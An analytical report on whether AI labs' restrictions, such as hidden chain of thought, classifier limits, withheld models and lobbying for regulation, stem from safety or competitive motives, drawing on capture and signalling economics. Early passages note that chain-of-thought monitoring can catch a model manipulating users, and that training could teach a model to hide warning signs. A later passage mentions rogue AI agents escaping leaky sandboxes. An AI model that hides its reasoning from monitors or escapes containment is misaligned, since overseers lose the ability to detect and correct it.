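# Telling safety-motivated AI restrictions apart from competitively motivated ones

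## What is being asked, and why it is hard to answer

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) usually give safety as their reason for restricting it. They hide part of what their models write, block some uses, keep some models from the public, and ask governments to regulate the whole industry. These restrictions may protect people from a dangerous technology, but they may also weaken the company's competitors, and critics of the large AI companies often say that this is their purpose. The question is whether an outsider can tell the two motives apart, and which observable facts would distinguish them.

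In this report, a restriction is a limit that a company places on its own AI, or asks the state to place on everyone's, and defends at least partly on safety grounds. The companies that matter most are the frontier labs, which train the most capable models of their time. In 2026 the standard examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Four kinds of restriction

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI trained its o1 model to do this and released it in September 2024, but chose to show users only a summary of the chain of thought. This practice is called hidden reasoning. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought among the factors behind the choice.

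According to the monitoring argument, OpenAI's staff can read a model's chain of thought for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, if it faithfully records how the model reaches its answer. This works only if OpenAI doesn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable, because the model might then learn to leave the warning signs out. But without that training, the reasoning may contain things OpenAI does not want customers to see, so the company withholds it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

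The competitive argument for hiding a model's chain of thought is that it makes distillation harder. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and a full chain of thought is more useful for this than an answer alone. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean roughly that OpenAI did not want other models to learn from reasoning work it had paid for.

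With limits on use, the public gets the model but cannot use it for everything. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a set of classifiers, programs that flag requests on risky subjects. If a classifier flags a biology question in the Claude app, the app passes the question to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time) and tells the user it has done so. This switch is called a fallback. If the flagged request comes from a developer's own software, the developer by default gets a refusal with the reason attached. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic's published account of the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, describes this setup. The new classifiers also cover cybersecurity, chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on frontier AI development. Anthropic at first hid the limit on frontier AI development from users, then agreed to make it visible, as Fortune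 (2026) reported.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available. In testing, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the requirements of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models. Readers can take this as caution beyond what the rules required, or as a decision made under no rule that anyone could hold the company to.

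The arrangement was still in place in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the version current that month is open only to vetted organisations, through trusted access programmes that give approved users a model with fewer limits. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards. Withholding a model and limiting its use therefore now overlap a good deal.

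The remaining kind is lobbying for rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic asked for compulsory testing, independent evaluation, and a legal power for government to block or deter the release of dangerous models. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) immediately predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of locking in its own dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

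On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed further measures, including evaluators stationed inside the labs and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report this alongside the reply from David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, who called the plan "regulatory capture", an accusation that had been made before. The term means regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs rather than the public. Sacks argued that an audit costs much the same regardless of a company's sales, so a large lab can absorb the cost but a startup may not be able to.

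### Why one act fits two motives

Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, a newsletter article on the Fable 5 limits, quotes a social media user who said of Anthropic's predicament that acts of sincere caution "often look exactly like the actions you'd take to entrench your own power". The capabilities that make a model dangerous are usually also the ones that make it valuable. A program that can break into any browser is a weapon, and many firms would pay for it. A careful company and a greedy one would also keep the model from many of the same people. If OpenAI hides a chain of thought from customers who might misread it, rivals can't see it either. Audits burden small companies whether they were proposed out of fear or to gain an advantage over competitors.

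The limit on frontier AI development makes the two motives even harder to tell apart. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic says it worries that Claude might speed up other developers, whose systems could pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". On this account, slowing competitors down is itself the safety measure. Transformer mentions a more elaborate argument that some people attribute to the company, in which a large lead would make an eventual pause more likely, and the leader could use its computing power during the pause to make AI safe. Someone who believes this will sincerely want, for safety's sake, the same lead over competitors that a profit-seeker wants. The reasoning may seem self-serving, and may well be wrong, but neither would make it insincere. Evidence that the limit hurts rivals can't show insincerity either, because we would expect that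 harm under both motives.

### Motive, stated reason and effect

People arguing about AI restrictions tend to treat three separate questions as one: why the decision-makers chose the restriction, what reason the company gave for it, and what effect it has.

A company's stated reasons for a restriction are the easiest to establish because they are on the record, though there may be more than one. For its frontier-development limit, Anthropic has cited the danger of speeding up less careful developers and, in the same paragraph of the system card, the clause in its terms of service that forbids customers to build competing models. It also cited national security to Fortune (2026). OpenAI included competitive advantage in its own list of reasons in 2024. Both companies have therefore disclosed a commercial reason, but not how much it influenced their decisions.

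Judging a restriction's effects takes different evidence from judging its motive: prices, market shares, who could and could not comply, and whether attacks became rarer. An effect can be good or bad whatever the motive. A board acting out of fear can adopt a rule that ruins small competitors, and a firm that restricts a dangerous capability to protect its margins can prevent a real attack. Sacks's point about fixed costs is about effects, and if it is right, it would be right even if Amodei had never thought about startups. VandeHei and Allen end their column by suggesting that the labs may deserve to be believed, which is a point about motive and doesn't change the startups' costs.

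Motive is the hard question because outsiders can only infer it. In a large company, a stated safety reason is probably more often true but incomplete than a pretext, though suspicion of pretext drives most of the debate. Researchers, lawyers, sales staff, executives and investors may all approve the same limit for different reasons. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that a good number of the staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think the strongest models inside their companies are now too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. There is no obvious reason to doubt these people, but their fear does not establish why executives approved any particular limit.

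A company may have both safety and commercial reasons for a restriction. One way to classify such cases is to call the restriction safety-motivated if the company would have adopted it even with no prospect of commercial gain, and competitively motivated if it would not have. This test gives debatable results in two cases. If the danger and the gain would each have been enough alone, the restriction counts as safety-motivated, which is generous to the company. If it took both together, the restriction counts as competitively motivated, which is harsh.

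### How much a fact can tell

A signature is an observable fact that is more likely under one motive than under the other. Its strength lies in its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fact under one motive divided by its probability under the other. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then fixes how far the fact should move an observer:

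odds after the fact = odds before the fact × likelihood ratio

An observer might start at odds of 1 to 1 between a safety motive and a competitive one. The probabilities that follow are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Learning that a restriction makes life harder for rivals is only weak evidence of a competitive motive. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a safety motive and a competitive motive are equally likely. A competitive motive would nearly always produce a restriction that hurts rivals, say with probability 0.9. A safety motive would often produce one too, for the reasons already given, say with probability 0.6. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 in favour of the competitive reading, and its probability rises from 50% to 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

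Now suppose the company gives up a large amount of revenue for a restriction that does its rivals no visible harm. Even a sincere company would not do this every time, so let the probability under the safety motive be 0.4. A company looking for an advantage would hardly ever do it, so let the probability under that motive be 0.05. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.05 = 8, which raises the probability of the safety motive from even odds to 8 / 9, or 89%. The lost revenue is less likely than the earlier fact under either motive, but it is much better evidence. Even a fact that one motive would lead us to expect is weak evidence for that motive if the other explains it about as well.

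Missing facts also count as evidence, but the absence of a strong signature may be only weak evidence. The probability that the company makes no such sacrifice is 0.6 under the safety motive and 0.95 under the competitive one. That ratio of about 1.6 raises the probability of a competitive motive only from 50% to 61%. Harm to rivals is the reverse case, because its absence is stronger evidence than its presence. The probability that a restriction does not hurt rivals at all is 0.4 under the safety motive and 0.1 under the competitive one, so finding no harm would raise the probability of a safety motive to 80%.

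Few observers start at even odds. Someone who thinks the competitive reading is 80% likely, and then sees evidence eight times as likely under a safety motive as under a competitive one (a ratio of 8), ends at 67% for safety. Five weaker facts with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 7.6, but only if they were independent given the motive, which they seldom are. Rivals' lost sales, rivals' complaints and newspaper stories about the complaints, for example, mostly reflect the same fact. Companies also know what outsiders look for. If a gesture takes little sacrifice, firms with either motive will make it, and its ratio will drift towards 1.

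### Three views

Most of the disagreement is about which numbers to put into this sum. Some people regard the restrictions as mostly competitive strategy, and draw on the economics of raising rivals' costs, in which a firm profits from a burden on itself if its competitors' costs rise by more. Others regard the restrictions as mostly what they claim to be, and rely on costly signals, which are acts that a firm without the safety motive would not find worthwhile. A third group thinks motive matters less than effect and accountability. Transformer argues this about the Fable 5 limits, saying that whether Anthropic means well "should not matter" and that people should ask who decides to impose such limits.

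The two camps that argue about motive expect companies to behave differently. A restriction should tighten when a competitor catches up if the motive is strategic, or when the danger grows if the motive is caution. A strategic company will tend to exempt itself from its own rule, while a cautious one has to explain any exemption it keeps. The camps also disagree about whether a company loses money by holding a model back, once publicity and paying partners are counted, and about whether the laws it asks for would burden it more than smaller firms. They differ, finally, on whether outsiders can check the company's stated reason. This matters to people concerned mainly with accountability, whatever the motive was, because the public is in much the same position with a sincere company nobody can check as with an insincere one.

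## The view that safety restrictions are mostly competitive strategy

Many critics of the large AI companies think the companies talk about danger mainly because fear is useful to them. They argue that frightened governments pass rules that burden competitors, and that a company that warns about its own product also gets credit for honesty. Some of these critics want hardly any regulation of AI and others want a lot, and not all of them think the companies' leaders are lying.

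### Who makes the accusation

David Sacks is the most politically influential person to make this accusation. In October 2025, as the White House's AI adviser, he wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked the attack, called it "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. By August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks was arguing that Anthropic frightens the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and that the rules then eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

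Sacks objects to some AI rules but not all. In March 2026 he criticised what he called a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips abroad, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site. In October he wrote that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his complaint that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

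Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, is more worried about restrictions on open-weight models. These are models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are published so that anyone can download, run and change them. In 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, according to Futurism. When Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out with AI in November 2025 and a US senator expressed alarm, LeCun replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." In the same post, quoted by Fortune (2025), he said their aim was to regulate open-source models out of existence. A year later he wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control. Faisal (2026),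 in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, also reports Anthropic's reply that it never sought a ban.

Other defenders of open models make the same case more mildly. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies that keep their weights private stand to gain if governments scrutinize companies that don't more closely. Amodei argues on safety grounds that developers who have released a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models agree that the developer loses control, but they see this as the main benefit of releasing the weights.

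On the right, Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company cannot afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly". On the left, Noah (2026) writes in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that President Trump is a fool to say AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow down.

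### Why a firm would want regulation

The theory behind these charges dates to 1971, when the economist George Stigler proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can compel people, which no firm can do, so it can offer firms things they cannot get by themselves. Stigler listed four: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitutes (butter producers want to suppress margarine), and price-fixing.

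Stigler expected firms to prefer limits on new competitors over cash from the government. His example was the American limit on oil imports. He estimated that it cost consumers $5 billion a year, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. The refiners didn't ask for cash because new refineries would have opened to claim a share of it. The official reason for the limit was national defence, but a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, since the treasury would have kept the money. Stigler was in effect comparing the rule the industry got with the one its stated purpose called for, and critics of AI companies can do the same.

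Stigler also tested the theory on truck weight limits, which every US state had in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. He compared the limits with how many trucks each state's farmers had, how long its average rail haul was, and how good its roads were. Farmers wanted heavy trucks. Railways minded trucks less where hauls were long, because trucks competed mainly over short distances. Good roads could bear more weight, so road quality stood for the public's interest in avoiding damage. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors mattered in the expected direction and together accounted for about half the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, the effect of road quality could not be distinguished from zero, while the farm and railway measures still mattered. These laws seem to have protected both roads and railways, and a reader could not have learned from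 their text how much they did of each.

Later economists have narrowed the theory. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though the idea now goes by that name. A retrospective in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in the article, the first being that Stigler "overclaims". In the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a rule that improves public safety on balance, such as compulsory drug trials, can still weaken competition because large firms bear its costs more easily.

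Stigler observed that small firms often do relatively well out of regulation because they have more influence in politics than in the market. This counts against the simplest version of the view that AI safety restrictions are competitive strategy. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. If AI regulation follows the same pattern, we should expect exemptions for small developers even in a law that large ones wanted.

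### Raising rivals' costs

It is less obvious why a firm would want a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983) explain this in *Raising Rivals' Costs* by comparing two ways a dominant firm can harm its smaller competitors. One is predatory pricing, in which the firm sells so cheaply that competitors leave, then raises its price. It loses money at first, often more than its victims because it sells more, and may never recover the loss. The other is to raise competitors' costs. They then produce less, the price rises, and the dominant firm can profit immediately, even if nobody leaves the market.

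A safety rule can exclude a company's rivals. Salop and Scheffman remark that a compulsory product standard may do so "while being virtually costless to the predator". If the rule is a law, it is also hard to reverse, so competitors have to take it seriously.

Under their condition, the rule is profitable if it raises the price at which the dominant firm can sell its pre-rule output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. The price will rise further if competitors' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) rises a lot, and if customers can't easily do without the product. If customers would leave rather than pay any more, the strategy fails.

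### A worked example

Two firms, a leader and a rival, sell the same product. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs either firm 40 to make. As in the economist Augustin Cournot's model, each firm picks the output that earns it the most profit given what the other produces.

If the leader's unit cost is *c* and the rival's is *d*, the leader's best output is half of (100 − *c* − the rival's output). The same holds for the rival with *d* in place of *c*. Solving the two equations together gives:

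leader's output = (100 − 2*c* + *d*) / 3

The leader's profit on each unit turns out to equal the number of units it sells, so its total profit is its output squared. With both costs at 40, each firm sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400. A safety rule then raises costs. The results depend on how it spreads them:

| Rule | Leader's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Leader sells | Rival sells | Price | Leader earns | Rival earns |
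|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Very uneven | 42 | 50 | 22 | 14 | 64 | 484 | 196 |
| Slightly uneven | 42 | 43 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 61.7 | 387 | 348 |
| Even | 50 | 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 278 | 278 |

The leader pays more for every unit under the very uneven rule but still earns 84 more than before. It would want this rule even if the rule prevented no harm, so its support is not evidence either way about whether the danger is real. The leader loses 122 under the even rule, so it would oppose that rule if it cared only about profit.

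A firm's support for a rule is therefore suspicious when the rule burdens its rivals more, but the slightly uneven rule shows that the difference has to be fairly large. Under the formula, the leader's output rises only if the rival's cost goes up by more than twice as much as the leader's. That threshold is specific to this model and would differ in other markets, but it isn't enough for a critic to show that a rule would hurt startups somewhat more than Anthropic.

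An equal burden on all firms doesn't always rule out a competitive motive either. Salop and Scheffman describe a case in which costs rise equally for every firm and the industry still earns more. This requires that newcomers can't easily enter, customers have few alternatives, and the rule raises marginal cost by more than average cost, so that the price rises by more than the average cost per unit does. The case would be relevant if the large labs all lobbied for the same rule. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for human control over AI or limits on it, as VandeHei and Allen report, but they backed different proposals.

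### Fixed costs and small firms

The rules in the table add a cost to each unit, but Sacks's complaint about audits concerns fixed costs, which a firm pays no matter how much it sells. A hypothetical $2 million audit would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 40% for one with $5 million.

Unlike a unit cost, a fixed cost doesn't affect how much a firm wants to produce, provided the firm stays in business. Suppose that each firm in the example must pay 200 for an audit and that there is no other rule. Both stay in business and earn 200 instead of 400, so the leader gains nothing. Now add the same audit to the very uneven rule. If both firms stayed, the leader would make 284 and the rival would lose 4, so the rival closes. The leader then has the market to itself, sells 29 units at a price of 71, and earns 641 after paying for the audit. The audit costs both firms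 the same, but it benefits the leader by driving out the rival. In practice, such a cost probably prevents new companies from starting more often than it closes existing ones.

Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs dealt with costs that vary with output. Economists took up fixed costs only later, so critics who cite the traditional theory against audits, whose cost is largely fixed, are applying it slightly beyond its original scope.

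VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks also says fixed costs are easiest to absorb when a company's product is a single model family. He contrasts this with "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building for themselves. If every model needs an audit, a firm with fifty small models might face fifty audits, while a large lab faces a few. VandeHei and Allen also report that AI safety advocates reply that small models carry their own risks, especially when people can download them and remove most of their safeguards. If they are right, exempting small models would leave those risks unaddressed, and a cautious company might reasonably oppose an exemption that would also help its competitors.

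### Why AI might be especially open to capture

The fullest recent statement of the argument as applied to AI comes from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. It starts with economist Bruce Yandle's account of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales out of principle, while bootleggers support it because it removes legal competition for their illegal sales. The politician who passes the ban can justify it by pointing to the Baptists. In R Street's version, the Baptists are AI safety advocates, many of whom it calls "undoubtedly sincere", and the bootleggers are the large AI companies.

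R Street thinks AI companies have a strong motive to seek laws that slow their rivals, because their market is so competitive. By its account, quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and five or six companies have each held the lead, with another ten close behind. A firm therefore can't count on keeping its customers by having the best model. The companies also have the means to influence legislation, because lawmakers depend on them for technical knowledge and they already have lobbyists and contacts in Washington, while the founders of future companies have no one to represent them there.

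R Street mentions that companies may also lobby for a moderate law to avoid the stricter ones they expect otherwise. This is self-interested but needn't involve any wish to hurt competitors. From outside, it would look much the same as lobbying that is meant to hurt them.

The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, makes a more specific argument, about liability. Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development asked for transparency and outside audits but, Erickson points out, said nothing about making AI companies pay for the harm their products do. Audits are fixed costs, whereas liability grows with what a product does, so it would fall heavily on Anthropic. (Erickson says Claude wrote nearly all of the column, including its conclusion that the campaign looks like regulatory capture. A chatbot's verdict adds no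 evidence, but the argument can stand without it.)

This is the same kind of comparison that Stigler made with the oil quotas, and I think a fair one has to allow for disasters. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter an accident big enough to bankrupt it. Someone who fears such an accident has good reason to want inspections beforehand, which explains why a sincere company would ask for audits. But liability could apply alongside audits, so the company's decision to leave it out is some evidence for Erickson's reading.

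### What one should observe if the view is right

If competition drives the restrictions, a company should favour rules that raise its competitors' costs much more than its own, and lose interest if lawmakers amend the rules to spread the costs evenly. The loss of interest would be stronger evidence than the initial support, because a company worried about danger has no reason to withdraw its support when only the distribution of costs has changed.

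If safety restrictions are mostly competitive strategy, they should tighten when competitors catch up, spare the company pushing for them, and target substitutes for its products. Open-weight models are substitutes for a closed lab's models, roughly as margarine is for butter, so a strategic company would press for limits on cheap open models even when they are less capable than the models it sells.

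Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei shared an essay calling for federal rules, as Nitzberg reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (2026). The rise would fit with investors thinking the rules would protect the company, but a single day proves very little. Anthropic also announced that day that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack modern encryption standards, which could also explain the rise. A better test would follow the shares of Anthropic and its competitors over many days on which such rules became more or less likely. Even that would only measure the effect investors expected the rules to have, not Amodei's reasons for wanting them.

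### From possible gain to actual motive

Salop and Scheffman assume a firm that maximises profit and work out when a cost-raising strategy would be profitable. Stigler likewise assumes that people use politics rationally to get what they want. Neither theory can prove that profit was the motive in a particular case, because both assume that motive from the start. They do show that a company could gain from a safety rule, which makes it reasonable to suspect a profit motive.

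A sincere company may also gain from an uneven rule. Suppose the leader in the two-firm example already spends 8 per unit on safety tests that no law requires. Its unit cost is 48 and the rival's is 40, so the leader earns about 215 and the rival about 514. A new rule then makes both firms test to a slightly higher standard, which brings both unit costs to 50. The leader's cost rises by 2 and the rival's by 10, exactly as under the very uneven rule, and the leader's profit rises to 278. But the rule has only removed a cost disadvantage that the leader took on voluntarily. Unless customers would pay extra for the testing, a firm that wanted only profit would not have tested, because it could have kept earning 400 with no tests and no rule. To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs to know what each firm spent on safety before the rule, as well as how much the rule added.

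The accusers are not consistent about motive. In March 2026, Sacks accepted that Anthropic might be acting from ideology, but said that "regardless" it was a form of regulatory capture, because it helps big companies and "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". That claim is about effects and leaves the motive open.

LeCun has wavered in a different way. In an October 2026 interview, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, meaning test environments that failed to keep the agents in (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes in the danger, but seven weeks later LeCun accused him of hyping it to keep control.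 Both charges could be true of someone who sincerely believes that AI is dangerous and that he should be in charge of it, but that person isn't the profit-seeker in the economists' models. The date LeCun gives, 2019, is also awkward for the commercial version of the view, because OpenAI had no commercial product to protect when it announced GPT-2 that year.

Opponents of the rules have interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune by investing in tech companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out. LeCun worked for Meta while it was releasing open models and now chairs an AI company, AMI Labs. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying he is for safety and against "blocking the spread of knowledge", a position shared by many people who don't own any part of an AI company. Still, in the worked example, the very uneven rule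 gives the leader 84 and takes 204 from the rival, so the rival's financial incentive to call the danger exaggerated is more than twice the leader's incentive to call it real.

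## The view that the restrictions are mostly what they claim to be

Other observers think the labs restrict their models mainly because the models are dangerous. They start from a standard argument in economics that a company under competitive pressure takes less care than the public needs. We would expect roughly these restrictions from a company whose leaders understood that argument and thought it applied to them, even if they were no better people than most executives.

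### Why competition leads to too little care

When a company's accident hurts outsiders, economists call the harm an externality. A company that had to pay for all the harm would keep spending on precautions until another dollar prevented only a dollar of damage. If it pays for only part of the harm, it stops sooner.

Suppose that $50 million of safety testing would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, and that the accident would do $20 billion of damage. The testing would prevent $200 million of expected damage, four times its cost. But a lab with only $3 billion can lose no more than that, so the testing would save the lab just $30 million, and a lab that counted only its own money would skip it. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the damage it causes judgment-proof. A lab with more than $5 billion would run the tests, provided the courts could make it pay, so the argument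 applies to the richest labs only for much larger disasters, the kind their leaders say they fear.

Limited assets are one of several distortions that Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds in the AI industry. Companies are racing for market share that they think they need to survive, which tilts their research budgets away from safety. Safety research also costs a lot before it produces anything, and competitors can then use much of it for free. And an AI accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation, including that of companies that had been careful. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, and argues for compulsory insurance.)

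Because AI labs share a reputation, even a selfish lab has a reason to want its rivals regulated. It would want to prevent their accidents, and would gain nothing from merely raising their costs.

### Why a sincere lab would want its rivals bound

A lab that takes extra care on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't. Felstead (2025) warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, and quotes a 2019 paper in which Amanda Askell and colleagues call it a collective action problem. All the labs would be better off if they all took care, but each believes it will do better by cutting corners.

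A lab in this position can consistently ask for a law requiring precautions that it doesn't yet take. Caution by one lab is expensive and may protect hardly anyone, while the same caution by every lab could protect many people. Both the externality argument and the theory of raising rivals' costs predict that a lab would ask for such a law before taking the precautions itself, so this behavior is weak evidence of motive, though critics often treat it as hypocrisy.

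Anthropic has moved towards this position. In February 2026 it narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the promise now holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It therefore lapses when competitors get close, which is when a delay would set Anthropic back the most and, on the externality argument, do the least good. I think the change shows that Anthropic saw delay as a real disadvantage to itself and not as a way to hurt competitors. It also shows that there is a limit to how much disadvantage the company will accept.

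Labs can't easily solve the problem by agreeing to slow down together, because antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage even useful cooperation on safety. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver. A law that binds everyone avoids this risk, so a lab that wanted a general slowdown for the public's sake would probably lobby for one, though a cartel would like such a law too.

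Limits on copying a model, or on using it to build new ones, depend on the further claim that the rival would be less careful than the original lab. The July 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gives this some support. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades, while Anthropic came first with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, so carelessness is a much more plausible reason for withholding a capability from the three companies that failed than from those two.

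A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had blamed the lack of a common legal minimum for a widening gap between a few companies with stronger controls and others that neglected basic safeguards. A company with stronger controls could want a binding rule for the same innocent reason as the leader in the earlier example, which paid for testing that no law required.

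### Companies that lobby for weaker rules

Large AI companies often oppose safety rules, which we would not expect if the rules mainly benefited them. In June 2026 an executive order asked AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. The period had reportedly been 90 days until lobbyists objected, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI of contradictions between what AI executives say and do, includes Anthropic's lobbying against testing and auditing proposals in California. Defenders of the labs sometimes argue that most corporate lobbying on AI has sought weaker rules. Only a full count could establish that, but believers in regulatory capture still have to explain the known cases.

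Profit motives can explain some of the positions labs take on safety rules. In the two-firm example, the leader gained from a rule that fell much more heavily on its rival and lost from one that fell equally on both, so a firm that cared only about profit would support some safety rules and fight others. A 90-day wait would fall mostly on the companies with the newest models, so we would expect a profit-seeking lab among them to oppose it. The theory can't easily explain why a large lab would oppose a rule that would hurt its smaller competitors far more than itself.

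This lobbying also doesn't support the view that the labs are sincere. A lab that believed competition was making everyone careless should have welcomed a longer testing period that applied to its rivals as well. ControlAI makes roughly this argument, presenting its list as evidence that the executives' actions contradict their warnings. A sincere lab might still oppose a badly designed rule, so the details of each proposal matter.

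The accusation of capture can also serve the accuser's interests, as it may for Sacks and LeCun. It is easy to make and hard to disprove, and it makes opposition to a rule sound like concern for small firms and the public. The accusation should therefore count for more when the accuser would have gained from the rule.

It helps to know what people on both sides said before they had money at stake. LeCun complains that Amodei's warnings go back to 2019. If so, Amodei began making them before he had money at stake, though someone who forms a belief without a commercial motive could acquire one later.

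### Costly signals

Since both sides can say whatever suits them, a costly signal is better evidence than a statement. Michael Spence worked out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, some job applicants produce 1 unit of value and others 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it is harder for the less productive applicants, so an amount *y* costs them *y* and the others only *y*/2.

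Now suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants would have to give up 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't study, while the more productive give up only 0.75 for the same gain, so they do. Employers therefore pay everyone correctly and will keep using the rule. They can infer productivity from education only because the less productive would have to give up more to get it. If both groups had to give up 0.75, everyone would study and employers would learn nothing.

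In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon applied the idea to governments that want other governments to believe them. He explains that leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens would punish them for abandoning, or they can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek later added instalment costs and reducible costs.

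In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They define a costly signal as a statement or act that the sender can't back down from without losing money, reputation or political standing.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI |
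|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | On breaking a public commitment | Policy statements; promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration; testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future, after the commitment | Continuing verification; accounting for the use of AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can offset them | Research on models that people can interpret; work on standards |

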